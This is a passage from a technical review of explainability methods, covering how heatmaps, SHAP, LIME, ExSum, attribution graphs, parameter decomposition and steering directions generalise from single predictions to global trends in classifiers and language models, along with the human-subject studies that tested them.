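Publication bias probably explains part of the disagreement. A researcher who clusters heatmaps and finds that a classifier recognises horses by a tag has a striking result, while one who finds nothing may not write it up. The case reports show that clustering can expose a hidden shortcut, but not how often it does. Many shortcuts may remain undiscovered, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes spurious correlations as common across popular datasets.

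The two kinds of study also give the auditor different images. In the horse dataset, about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged photograph about 89% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown shortcuts assumes that the auditor has no marked images. SpRAy would fail under that assumption too, since no method can cluster images that are missing from the sample. Their negative result is a realistic warning for anyone who audits a model without its training data, but it does not directly test clustering.

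The successes also mostly involve shortcuts that are visible and confined to one part of the image, such as tags, watermarks and borders. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried ACE, which discovers concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering them. Clustering can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut has a segment of its own, but the segmentation isolated the tag in just 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

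Even a good cluster needs someone to interpret it. A person has to know what swimming trunks are to find the men's upper bodies among them suspicious, and in a medical dataset it might take a radiologist to recognise that a pattern has nothing to do with the disease. Interpretation was also difficult for wind in the audio test, because the method found the right sound but described it too vaguely to be much help. An auditor cannot assume that the explanations are accurate either because, as Anders and colleagues note, people can build models whose explanations hide what the predictions depend on.

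Testing a suspected feature is easier than finding one. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a quick check for text classifiers, which uses examples that contain the suspected cue but don't have the label associated with it. If the model relies on the cue, it should predict that label more often for these examples than for examples without the cue. For instance, if a model marks 30% of genuine reviews containing the word "Christmas" as spam, but only 5% of those without it, the model may be relying on the word. The next step is to rewrite reviews with and without the word and see whether the model's prediction changes.

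This check needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The horse dataset had few, if any, because the tag appeared almost exclusively on photographs of horses. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car created one.

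## What readers conclude from local explanations

The tag in the horse photographs became a finding about the classifier only when someone looked at the heatmaps and generalized from them. People usually do this informally, by reading a few explanations, noticing a common pattern, and assuming that the model behaves the same way on other inputs. This gives them a rule for new inputs, which is the sense of "global trend" that matters most to auditors. One way to test such a rule is to state it precisely and count how often it holds. Another is to ask the person who believes it to predict what the model will do.

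### Turning an impression into a rule

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) presents a way to count how often general claims about a model's explanations hold. Its main example is a version of the language model RoBERTa that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 95.6% accuracy. Each prediction is explained with a SHAP value for each word, scaled so that the largest in the dataset has a size of 1. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might easily conclude from these scores that the classifier gives strongly positive words a large positive score and ignores stop words, common words such as "for" and "the" that carry little meaning.

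An ExSum rule (the name is short for "explanation summary") specifies a class of words and the range in which their attributions should lie. Each rule gets three scores, estimated from a dataset:

- *Coverage* is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is the share of those words whose attributions really do lie in the range.
- *Sharpness* is 1 minus the probability that the attribution of a randomly chosen word would lie in the range, not counting exact matches.

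Sharpness is necessary because any rule becomes valid if its range is wide enough. A range of −1 to 1 has a validity of 100% but carries no information.

Zhou and colleagues formalised the impression about "memorable" as a rule that words with a higher sentiment score than "memorable" in the dataset's ratings, such as "flawless" and "charming", have attributions between 0.48 and 1. The rule covers 1.6% of words and its sharpness is 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. One likely reason is that SHAP values must add up to a fixed total, so several positive words in the same review have to split that total.

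The impression had some basis. Only 0.2% of random words have an attribution in that range, and strongly positive words are about 15 times as likely to have one. Even so, the rule is almost always wrong. Raising its validity to 90% requires widening the range to −0.01 to 1, which also contains the attributions of about 71% of random words. The wider range supports only the weaker claim that a strongly positive word rarely counts against a review.

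The belief about stop words is more accurate, but only 64% of them have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05. More than a third therefore have attributions too large for a reader to ignore. Zhou and colleagues trace part of this to grammar. SHAP masks words to measure their effect, but masking a stop word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier tends to rate ungrammatical sentences as more negative. Some of the apparent importance of stop words may therefore come from the way SHAP perturbs the text.

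### Reading one review, ten or thirty

Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who generalise from a few explained reviews. One reader adopts the range that contains the middle 90% of the attributions it sees for a class of words. Another starts by believing that stop words have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, and averages this range with the one it observes. The reviews they read were chosen at random, and the table gives the average validity of their rules on new reviews. The figures in brackets, calculated from the sharpness scores, are how often a random word's attribution would lie in the same range.

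| Reviews read | Positive words, observed range | Stop words, observed range | Stop words, with prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% (44%) | 73% (67%) | 58% (47%) |
| 10 | 75% (68%) | 84% (75%) | 56% (44%) |
| 30 | 82% (74%) | 86% (76%) | 57% (45%) |

For positive words, a rule drawn from a single review is hardly better than chance, and its validity had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points between runs. Ten reviews improve validity, but most of the gain comes from a wider range. The reader who starts with a mistaken belief learns almost nothing from additional reviews, because that belief always gets half the weight.

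Using submodular pick, which selects reviews that cover many important features, did not generally make the rules more valid. With ten reviews, the validity of the observed range for stop words fell from 84% to 72%. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happened because a deliberately varied selection under-represents common words. Such a selection may be useful for finding unusual behaviour but give a poor estimate of typical behaviour.

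A careful person can do better with more data. Zhou and colleagues used 300 sentences to write nine rules that together cover every word, and adjusted the rules' attribution ranges to reach about 90% validity. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules' validity was 89.4%, about 15 percentage points above the roughly 75% that random attributions would achieve with ranges of the same width.

The best rule is that attributions for strongly negative adjectives lie between −1 and −0.06, which holds about 92% of the time, compared with about 17% for random words. Strongly positive words need a looser range, from 0.01 to 1. The range for weakly positive words has to extend down to −0.11, so these words often count against a review.

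Each set of rules took about three hours to write, even with software that displayed the exceptions and adjusted the ranges automatically. Someone also had to decide which properties of words the rules could mention. The alternative, computing a separate range for every word seen in 30 random reviews, was quick but produced more than 500 rules, with very different ranges for similar words. The list was too long to keep in mind, and it still covered only about half of the words in new reviews.

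### Choosing a classifier and noticing snow

Zhou and colleagues simulated their readers, but "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested real ones. In its first experiment, people compared two classifiers that separated posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The other was trained on a cleaned dataset, from which many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere had been removed. The original classifier was more accurate on ordinary test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

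Online workers with no particular knowledge of machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with up to six words in each, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The researchers tested each combination of explanation method and way of selecting posts on 100 people. People usually chose correctly with every combination. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removed influential words one by one, and much better with submodular pick than with a random selection. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset and still missed the problem.

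In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw explanations of ten posts and marked words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier and showed it to new workers. After three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in total, accuracy on the web pages had improved. Workers largely agreed on what to remove. With submodular pick they deleted an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these.

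For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, including one wolf labelled as a husky and one husky labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

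The change is large, but some of it may have come from the students seeing the photographs a second time, and 12 of them had already suspected the snow. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, because a single rule described nearly all of the classifier's behaviour and the cue was visible and easy to name. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted shortcuts, where neither condition always held, most kinds of explanation did not lead people to reject the bad models.

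### Predicting the model's next answer

Recognising that a word or a patch of snow is irrelevant takes less understanding than predicting what a model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics could predict models' behaviour. The students took 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions, some about networks that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and others about networks that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

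One test measured whether explanations of some inputs help with others:

1. The student studies 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. The student predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student studies the original 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Any improvement between steps 2 and 4 should come from the explanations. The model was wrong on half of the new inputs, so a student who gave the true label each time would score 50%. In another test, students saw an input with the model's output, with or without an explanation, and predicted the output for a slightly edited version. The table shows how explanations changed students' accuracy, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

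| Explanation | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Similar known case | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Steps across the decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the first column bears on global trends. Students started at about 70% accuracy, and no kind of explanation clearly improved on that. But the intervals are wide enough that a useful effect is still possible. LIME's effect could be anywhere from a 3-point drop in accuracy to a gain of nearly 15 points. The students also had to rely on memory, because they could not look back at the 16 explanations while making predictions.

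When Hase and Bansal pooled the two tests and split the results by type of data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 ± 8.8 points on the census records but by only 1.0 ± 9.6 on the reviews. This may be because the census network was closer to linear, so that the weights around one person applied to many others. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a single linear model had a low average error on the same dataset, which fits this explanation, although they were imitating a different model. LIME's result on the census records and the one for similar known cases were the only two of 20 comparisons to pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. If no method worked, about one would pass by chance on average, so neither result is secure.

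In one failure, the model labelled a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor for that label was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", and the model labelled it negative. An anchor applies only while its word remains. This condition kept students from applying the explanation too widely, but it also meant the anchor could not help them predict the new label.

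People have had similar difficulties with other forms of explanation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an experiment in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports that people struggled to work out what such a system could do from explanations in ordinary language.

### Feeling that one understands

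Readers may not be able to tell which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's output, and found no evidence that the ratings predicted the students' accuracy. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) measured how readers' confidence in their understanding changed when they were tested on it. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest with seven features predicted each borrower's risk of default, and a table showed 16 loan requests with each relevant cell coloured according to its SHAP value. Participants could sort the table, draw another 16 requests or enter an invented borrower, so they could see many more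 explanations than Hase and Bansal's students.

Participants had up to ten minutes to explore. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked in general, answered eight questions about its predictions for other borrowers, and saw how many they got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people recruited through a university did this under supervision, and 107 did it online after first seeing the predictions without explanations.

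| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing the results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating. The online group's final rating was lower than its rating before seeing any explanations. Having to put their understanding into words reduced the supervised group's confidence, but the online group's confidence barely changed until they saw the results. Readers who never get feedback may therefore remain too confident.

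Most people evidently decided that they had overrated their understanding of the model. Their lower self-ratings don't directly measure how well they understood it, and some may have overreacted to a few wrong answers, especially since six of the questions required choosing among five ranges of risk.

Chromik and colleagues suspected that SHAP encourages this by reducing interactions between features to one number per feature. In the running example, someone who saw only the identical SHAP values at (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) might reasonably think that x1 and x2 each add something on their own, and would have no reason to expect a negative output at (2, −1, 0). People new to AI may be especially vulnerable. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that they gain less from explanations than experts do but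 are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant: SHAP values, the smallest changes that would alter the outcome, and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied. All nine assumed that the trends in one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants.

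People with access to all three explanations at once did not reliably correct their mistakes. They tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive, then treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. One participant asked for the model's overall ranking of features and was merely confused when it differed from the ranking for the applicant.

In a larger online experiment, 316 participants each saw either SHAP values or curves for two applicants, then used the same kind of explanation to answer ten questions about two others. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Two of the six were about the model in general, such as whether one factor was the most important for all applicants. The other four were about the applicant but required information the explanation didn't give, such as what raising a feature would do when only its SHAP value was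 known.

Participants who had only the explanation and a short note about its meaning recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 16.4% for the curves. These percentages combine all six unanswerable questions, so they do not separately measure how often participants overgeneralised from one applicant to others. The group's accuracy over all ten questions was below 50% for both kinds of explanation, whereas answering "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%.

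Other participants practised beforehand with a chat assistant. A language model interpreted their questions and worded the replies, while ordinary programs calculated the explanations. If the explanation on the screen could not answer a question, one version of the assistant explained why. In a later test without the assistant, participants who had used this version recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 34.3% for the curves. These figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6% with another version, which also supplied an explanation that did answer the question.

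Accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, from 67.6% without the assistant to 80.4% with the fuller version, so participants had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But the groups with an assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and the extra time may explain some of the improvement. The language model also corrected one inference at a time, which is easier than writing an accurate summary of a whole model.

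Asking for explanations that are easier to understand may not help. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people gave the highest ratings for ease to explanations whose contents they understood well but whose omissions they misjudged. Nor do global explanations written by developers necessarily solve the problem. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), researchers judged that the intended readers would probably not understand almost any of the explanations that developers had written, whether of single predictions or of the whole model. (This was the researchers' own judgement, and they did not test it on those readers.)

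### Why a conclusion fails

A careful reader can still reach a false conclusion if the explanations are wrong. Reading more explanations does not help if they are all wrong in the same way, as when an irrelevant term in x3 was added to both scores of the running example. ExSum would not detect such errors, because it compares a rule with the attributions, not with the model. If an explanation method gave every word an attribution of zero, the rule "all attributions are zero" would have perfect coverage, validity and sharpness. Detecting such errors requires editing inputs and checking whether the model's outputs change as the explanations imply.

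When the explanations are accurate but the reader has seen too few, a rule that fits the cases already read can fail on new ones, and reading more cases corrects the mistake. The separate ranges for each word fitted all the reviews used to make them, but when they were made from 30 random reviews, their validity on new reviews averaged 78%. Zhou and colleagues planned a rule that people's names have positive attributions, because the first few they saw did. With more data, they found that names had small attributions, some positive and some negative.

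More cases do not help when the model has no simple trend to find. The validity of the nine rules for film reviews fell only from 90.7% to 89.4% on new sentences, so a lack of data was not their main weakness. They were vague because words of the same kind had widely different attributions. The attributions could vary this much because the classifier is complicated, or because the rules leave out whatever determines them.

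In the running example with standard normal inputs, a rule that predicts the sign of x1's slope without using x2 is right only half the time, however many gradients one collects. Even a simple trend can therefore be invisible to someone who considers one feature at a time.

Zhou and colleagues found a trend of this kind when they used LIME to explain a second classifier, which decides whether two questions have the same meaning. When the classifier decided that the meanings differed, a word that appeared in both questions usually had nearly the same attribution in each, to within 0.07. When it decided that they matched, the margin had to be 0.18 to reach the same validity. A fixed range for each word could not express this rule, because it depends on the word's attribution in the other question. A baseline with more than 2,000 ranges, one per word, had a validity of 84.4% on new data and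 covered 82.3% of the words. Zhou and colleagues' 11 rules had a validity of 90.0% and covered all the words, at nearly the same sharpness.

Experiments that record only whether people predict a model correctly cannot show why they fail. Zhou and colleagues suggest that misunderstood explanations may be a major reason for the mostly negative results of such studies, but Hase and Bansal's students may also have had inaccurate explanations, too few examples or a model with no simple trend. An experiment could separate these possibilities by checking the explanations against edited inputs, asking participants to write down the rules they inferred, and scoring those rules on new explanations before testing anyone's predictions. If the explanations were accurate and the rules valid and sharp, but predictions were still poor, the participants' difficulty would be in predicting outputs from attributions.

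## Local and global accounts of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. SHAP and LIME can estimate which words in a prompt matter most, as they did for film reviews, but many researchers also want to know what steps inside the model lead from the prompt to the prediction. An explanation of these steps covers one prompt, and it is again unclear how far it applies to others.

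Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, using weights that determine how much each token takes from the earlier ones. MLP layers are small feedforward networks that process each token's vector separately.

### A graph for one prompt

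Single neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for these layers called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates the layers' outputs using millions of units, only about a hundred of which are active at each token. The researchers call these units features, although the units are inside the model rather than in its input. One feature might be active on the word "digital", and another when the model is about to name a sport.

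Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time across a varied set of prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so it excluded the easiest cases.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement until it matches the original exactly on that prompt:

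1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale its vectors.
2. Hold these numbers fixed in the replacement model.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

With the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier features, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens and the corrections. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

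A = a · w

where a is the activity of s, and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to a, with the fixed numbers treated as constants. If a feature for "digital" has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions form the *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

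In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their initials, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG". When the researchers reversed the activity of one word's features, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

They also compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of switching features off in the original model. For pairs of features, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a change, its effects in the corrected replacement and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. These experiments test whether a graph describes the computation on its own prompt, not whether it would also describe another prompt.

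### What holding attention fixed leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show what information attention moves, but not why the model attends to the tokens it does. For example, they asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

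A similar problem arises in the running example, x1 · x2, if x1 is treated as an attention weight. Fixing x1 at 2, its value at the point (2, 1, 0), leaves the linear function 2 · x2. This function gives the correct output of 2 at that point, but its gradient is (0, 2, 0), while the true gradient is (1, 2, 0). At (−2, −1, 0), it gives −2 instead of 2.

Collecting more of these explanations does not by itself solve the problem. At any input, the gradient with x1 held fixed is (0, x1, 0). With standard normal inputs, the average outer product is diag(0, 1, 0), so x1 appears irrelevant even though reversing its sign reverses the output. The theorem that the gradient outer product matrix identifies the relevant subspace does not apply here, because it requires true gradients. However, the slope for x2 always equals x1, so regressing that slope on the inputs would reveal the missing dependence.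 How explanations vary between inputs can therefore reveal information that each explanation leaves out.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) holds more of the computation fixed and works on the original model, without a transcoder. It treats the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear factors in the MLP layers as constants. It then computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying this matrix by the prompt's token vectors reproduces the model's output vector almost exactly.

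The exactness comes largely from the method, which treats the nonlinear factors as constants so that the remaining steps only multiply and add. The function 2 · x2 is also exact at (2, 1, 0), but it is badly wrong at (−2, −1, 0). Reproducing the output for one prompt is therefore no evidence that the matrix works for another, where the constants would differ. Finding a global trend would require comparing the matrices from many prompts or explaining how the constants change.

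### Weights that hold across prompts

Some connections in an attribution graph do not depend on the prompt. If feature s writes to a token's vector and feature t reads from the same vector at a later layer, the direct connection between them has a constant strength V. Ameisen and colleagues call V a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the direction t reads and the sum of the directions s writes in the layers between them. The direct contribution on any prompt is V times the activity of s, so a table of virtual weights might seem to be the global account that separate graphs lack.

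Many large virtual weights are meaningless. A vector with 1,000 entries has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if millions of features share it, many must overlap. Two features can therefore have a large virtual weight even if no ordinary text activates both, in which case the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

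Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a four-feature example in which the weights revealed a capacity that ordinary inputs almost never used. Interference makes such evidence harder to use in a language model, because a large weight may reflect either a rare but real mechanism or an accidental overlap, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

One remedy is to bring back information about which features occur together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from a large body of text:

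V · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

The fraction is the average activity of the source feature s, with more weight on tokens where the target feature t is more active. If two features have a virtual weight of 3 but are never active together, their adjusted weight is 0. If another pair has a virtual weight of 0.2, but the source has an activity of 5 whenever the target is active, the adjusted weight is 1. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

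The adjusted weight is close to an average of the direct contributions in many attribution graphs, so it is a global summary built from local explanations. It also has the weaknesses of a sample average. If one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters. Some tiny virtual weights also become large after the adjustment because their features often occur together, so the ranking depends heavily on the text as well as the model.

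### Addition as a complete test

The other remedy is to study a narrower range of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. They kept only features that were active on at least ten of these prompts, and most of the virtual weights between those features became interpretable.

For 36 + 59, the attribution graph had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. On the second path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which supported answers ending in 5. The virtual weights showed a more general version of this arrangement across the full set of sums. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

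This is a good example of a local explanation revealing a global trend. The researchers could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums rather than only a sample. The plots also exposed mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples in ordinary text. One feature was active when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, but they had thought it was active on any sum ending in 5.

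Few language tasks have a short list of possible inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A person might describe all twelve completions with one rule, but the graphs use different features for different prompts. The researchers often group similar features by hand, but they note that this makes it difficult to study whether a mechanism generalises.

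They had some success outside arithmetic. For instance, the virtual weights into features for "harmful requests" came from features for specific kinds of harm. On the whole, though, they found the global connections difficult to understand. The virtual weights also omit connections that pass through attention. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, which makes it easier to collect many graphs but does not solve the problem of combining them.

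### Clustering tokens by their parameter gradients

Another approach is to identify which weights a prediction depends on, without considering the features. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjectured that language models learn many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list. If two predictions use the same skill, a small change to the weights involved should affect both, and their parameter gradients should be similar.

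Parameter gradients can show similarities between predictions that input gradients do not show. In the running example, the points (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) have opposite input gradients, although both predictions rely on the same multiplication. Clustering by parameter gradient would put the two points together if they had the same true label.

Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in the Pythia series, which has 19 million weights apart from those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They selected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least about 90%, and excluded many that it could have predicted by copying an earlier phrase. For each token, they computed the parameter gradient and scaled it to length one. They measured the similarity of two gradients by

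1 − θ/π

where θ is the angle between them. This is 1 for identical directions, 1/2 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. They then used spectral clustering, the technique that Lapuschkin and colleagues had applied to heatmaps, to divide the tokens into groups.

The examples they describe came from a division into 400 clusters. They chose this number, so it is not an estimate of how many skills the model has. Many clusters had a recognisable theme. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for a similar reason. One cluster was more abstract and contained different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence.

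Michaud and colleagues checked the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different ones, but the cluster sizes did not match the subtasks' known frequencies. On a plot of log size against log rank, the slope was about −1.1 instead of the expected −1.4. For Pythia, their theory predicted a slope of −1.08 and they measured −1.24, a difference they considered within the method's large margin of error. They repeated the clustering with another small model, trained on children's stories, and again found some recognisable patterns, such as "time" after "Once upon a".

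These checks suggest that parameter gradients contain information about skills, but they are weak evidence for rules that hold on new text. The researchers judged the Pythia clusters by reading the tokens in them. A stronger test would assign new tokens to clusters and then check whether altering the weights associated with a cluster changed the model's predictions for the new tokens in that cluster but not for others.

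The method also puts each token in only one cluster, which assumes that each prediction uses a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes instead of all at once, which is consistent with most predictions drawing on several skills.

### Dividing the weights into parts

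*Parameter decomposition* allows a prediction to use several mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the complete list of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The aim is to find a single set of components that applies to all inputs. Only a few of these components should matter for any one input, so a local explanation is a short list drawn from the shared set.

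To find out which components an input uses, one can estimate the effect of removing each one from a derivative:

f(θ) − f(θ − P) ≈ ∇f · P

Here the derivatives are of the output with respect to the weights. This estimate can be inaccurate when removing a component is a large change. If the output is w² and w = 2, the derivative is 4, so removing w should lower the output by about 4 · 2 = 8, but the output actually falls by 4. According to the paper, such gradient-based estimates are somewhat accurate in many circumstances, but not always. The researchers also tested a small artificial model by removing random combinations of components that an input supposedly did not use.

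*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It splits each of 24 weight matrices into *subcomponents* that each respond to one direction in the layer's input and write one direction to its output. A separate network learns to predict which subcomponents matter at each token. The method removes other subcomponents, wholly or partly, and measures how much the model's predictions change, instead of relying on a derivative.

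The unneeded subcomponents should be removable in *any* combination, not only all together. Suppose an output is 5 + 3 − 3, with one subcomponent supplying each number. Removing only the second changes the output to 2, and removing only the third changes it to 8. Removing both leaves it at 5, which could wrongly suggest that only the first matters.

This requirement matters when combining local explanations. Suppose one prompt needs subcomponents 1 and 2, and another needs 2 and 3. If the model works on each prompt with any combination of the subcomponents that prompt doesn't need, a model containing 1, 2 and 3 will work on both. Without that guarantee, adding subcomponent 3 could make the model fail on the first prompt, so combining two correct local explanations could produce a wrong one.

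The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents in total, and an average of 205 at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss on validation text (a lower loss means better predictions) and compared each result with the original model at earlier stages of its training.

| Subcomponents kept | Validation loss | Share of training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
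| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

These results come from testing the whole catalogue on evaluation text, a test the clusters of parameter gradients lacked. The small set of subcomponents chosen for each token preserves much of the model's behaviour, but the result in the last row only matches that of the original model 12% of the way through training.

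The stricter requirement holds only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to reduce the supposedly unneeded subcomponents, and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that a decomposition need not fully resist such a search to be desirable. Still, combining explanations is not guaranteed to be safe in every case.

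The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 across an eightfold range of available subcomponents, so the catalogue did not become more fragmented as its capacity grew. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the capacity available. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to their removal test, because an artificially narrow subcomponent would interfere with other predictions when left on. This may help with the problem seen in the "during" prompts, although they did not test it on Haiku.

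Some subcomponents were specific, such as one active on the word "it", while others described behaviour across nearly all text. Two subcomponents in the second layer mattered at 97% and almost 100% of tokens, and together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the first of these on a set of prompts sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same weight matrix had little effect. The pair acted across several attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, so explaining one head at a time would have split a single trend into separate parts.

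### Concept directions from gradient outer products

The recursive feature machine, which repeatedly uses a gradient outer product matrix to improve a kernel machine, can also find directions inside a language model that correspond to concepts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) starts with prompts that differ in how strongly they express a concept. It records the model's internal vectors for these prompts and fits a recursive feature machine to predict the concept from the vectors. The main eigenvectors of the final gradient outer product matrix are the concept's directions. The paper uses these directions to detect the concept and to steer the model by altering its internal vectors as it runs.

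The gradients here are taken from the fitted predictor, not from the language model. They show which directions in the internal vectors help to predict the concept, which may not be the ones the language model uses to produce its output. Steering helps to identify the directions the model uses, because if adding a direction changes the model's text in the expected way, later layers must respond to it.

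A gradient outer product matrix also leaves the sign of each direction undetermined, because v and −v give the same outer product. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) determines the sign from the direction's correlation with the labels. It keeps only the main eigenvector, which works well if the concept depends mostly on one direction. If the concept depended on the product of two directions, as in x1 · x2, the two largest eigenvalues could be equal, and neither direction would be enough alone.

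Researchers often use simpler methods for the same purpose. The simplest subtracts the average internal vector for prompts without the concept from the average for prompts with it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes this method, along with principal components, two kinds of regression and recursive feature machines. The paper compares samples with and without an added prefix, so a direction might reflect the wording of the prefix instead of the intended concept. Testing the direction on prompts that express the concept without the prefix would help rule this out.

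### Derivatives averaged over a thousand prompts

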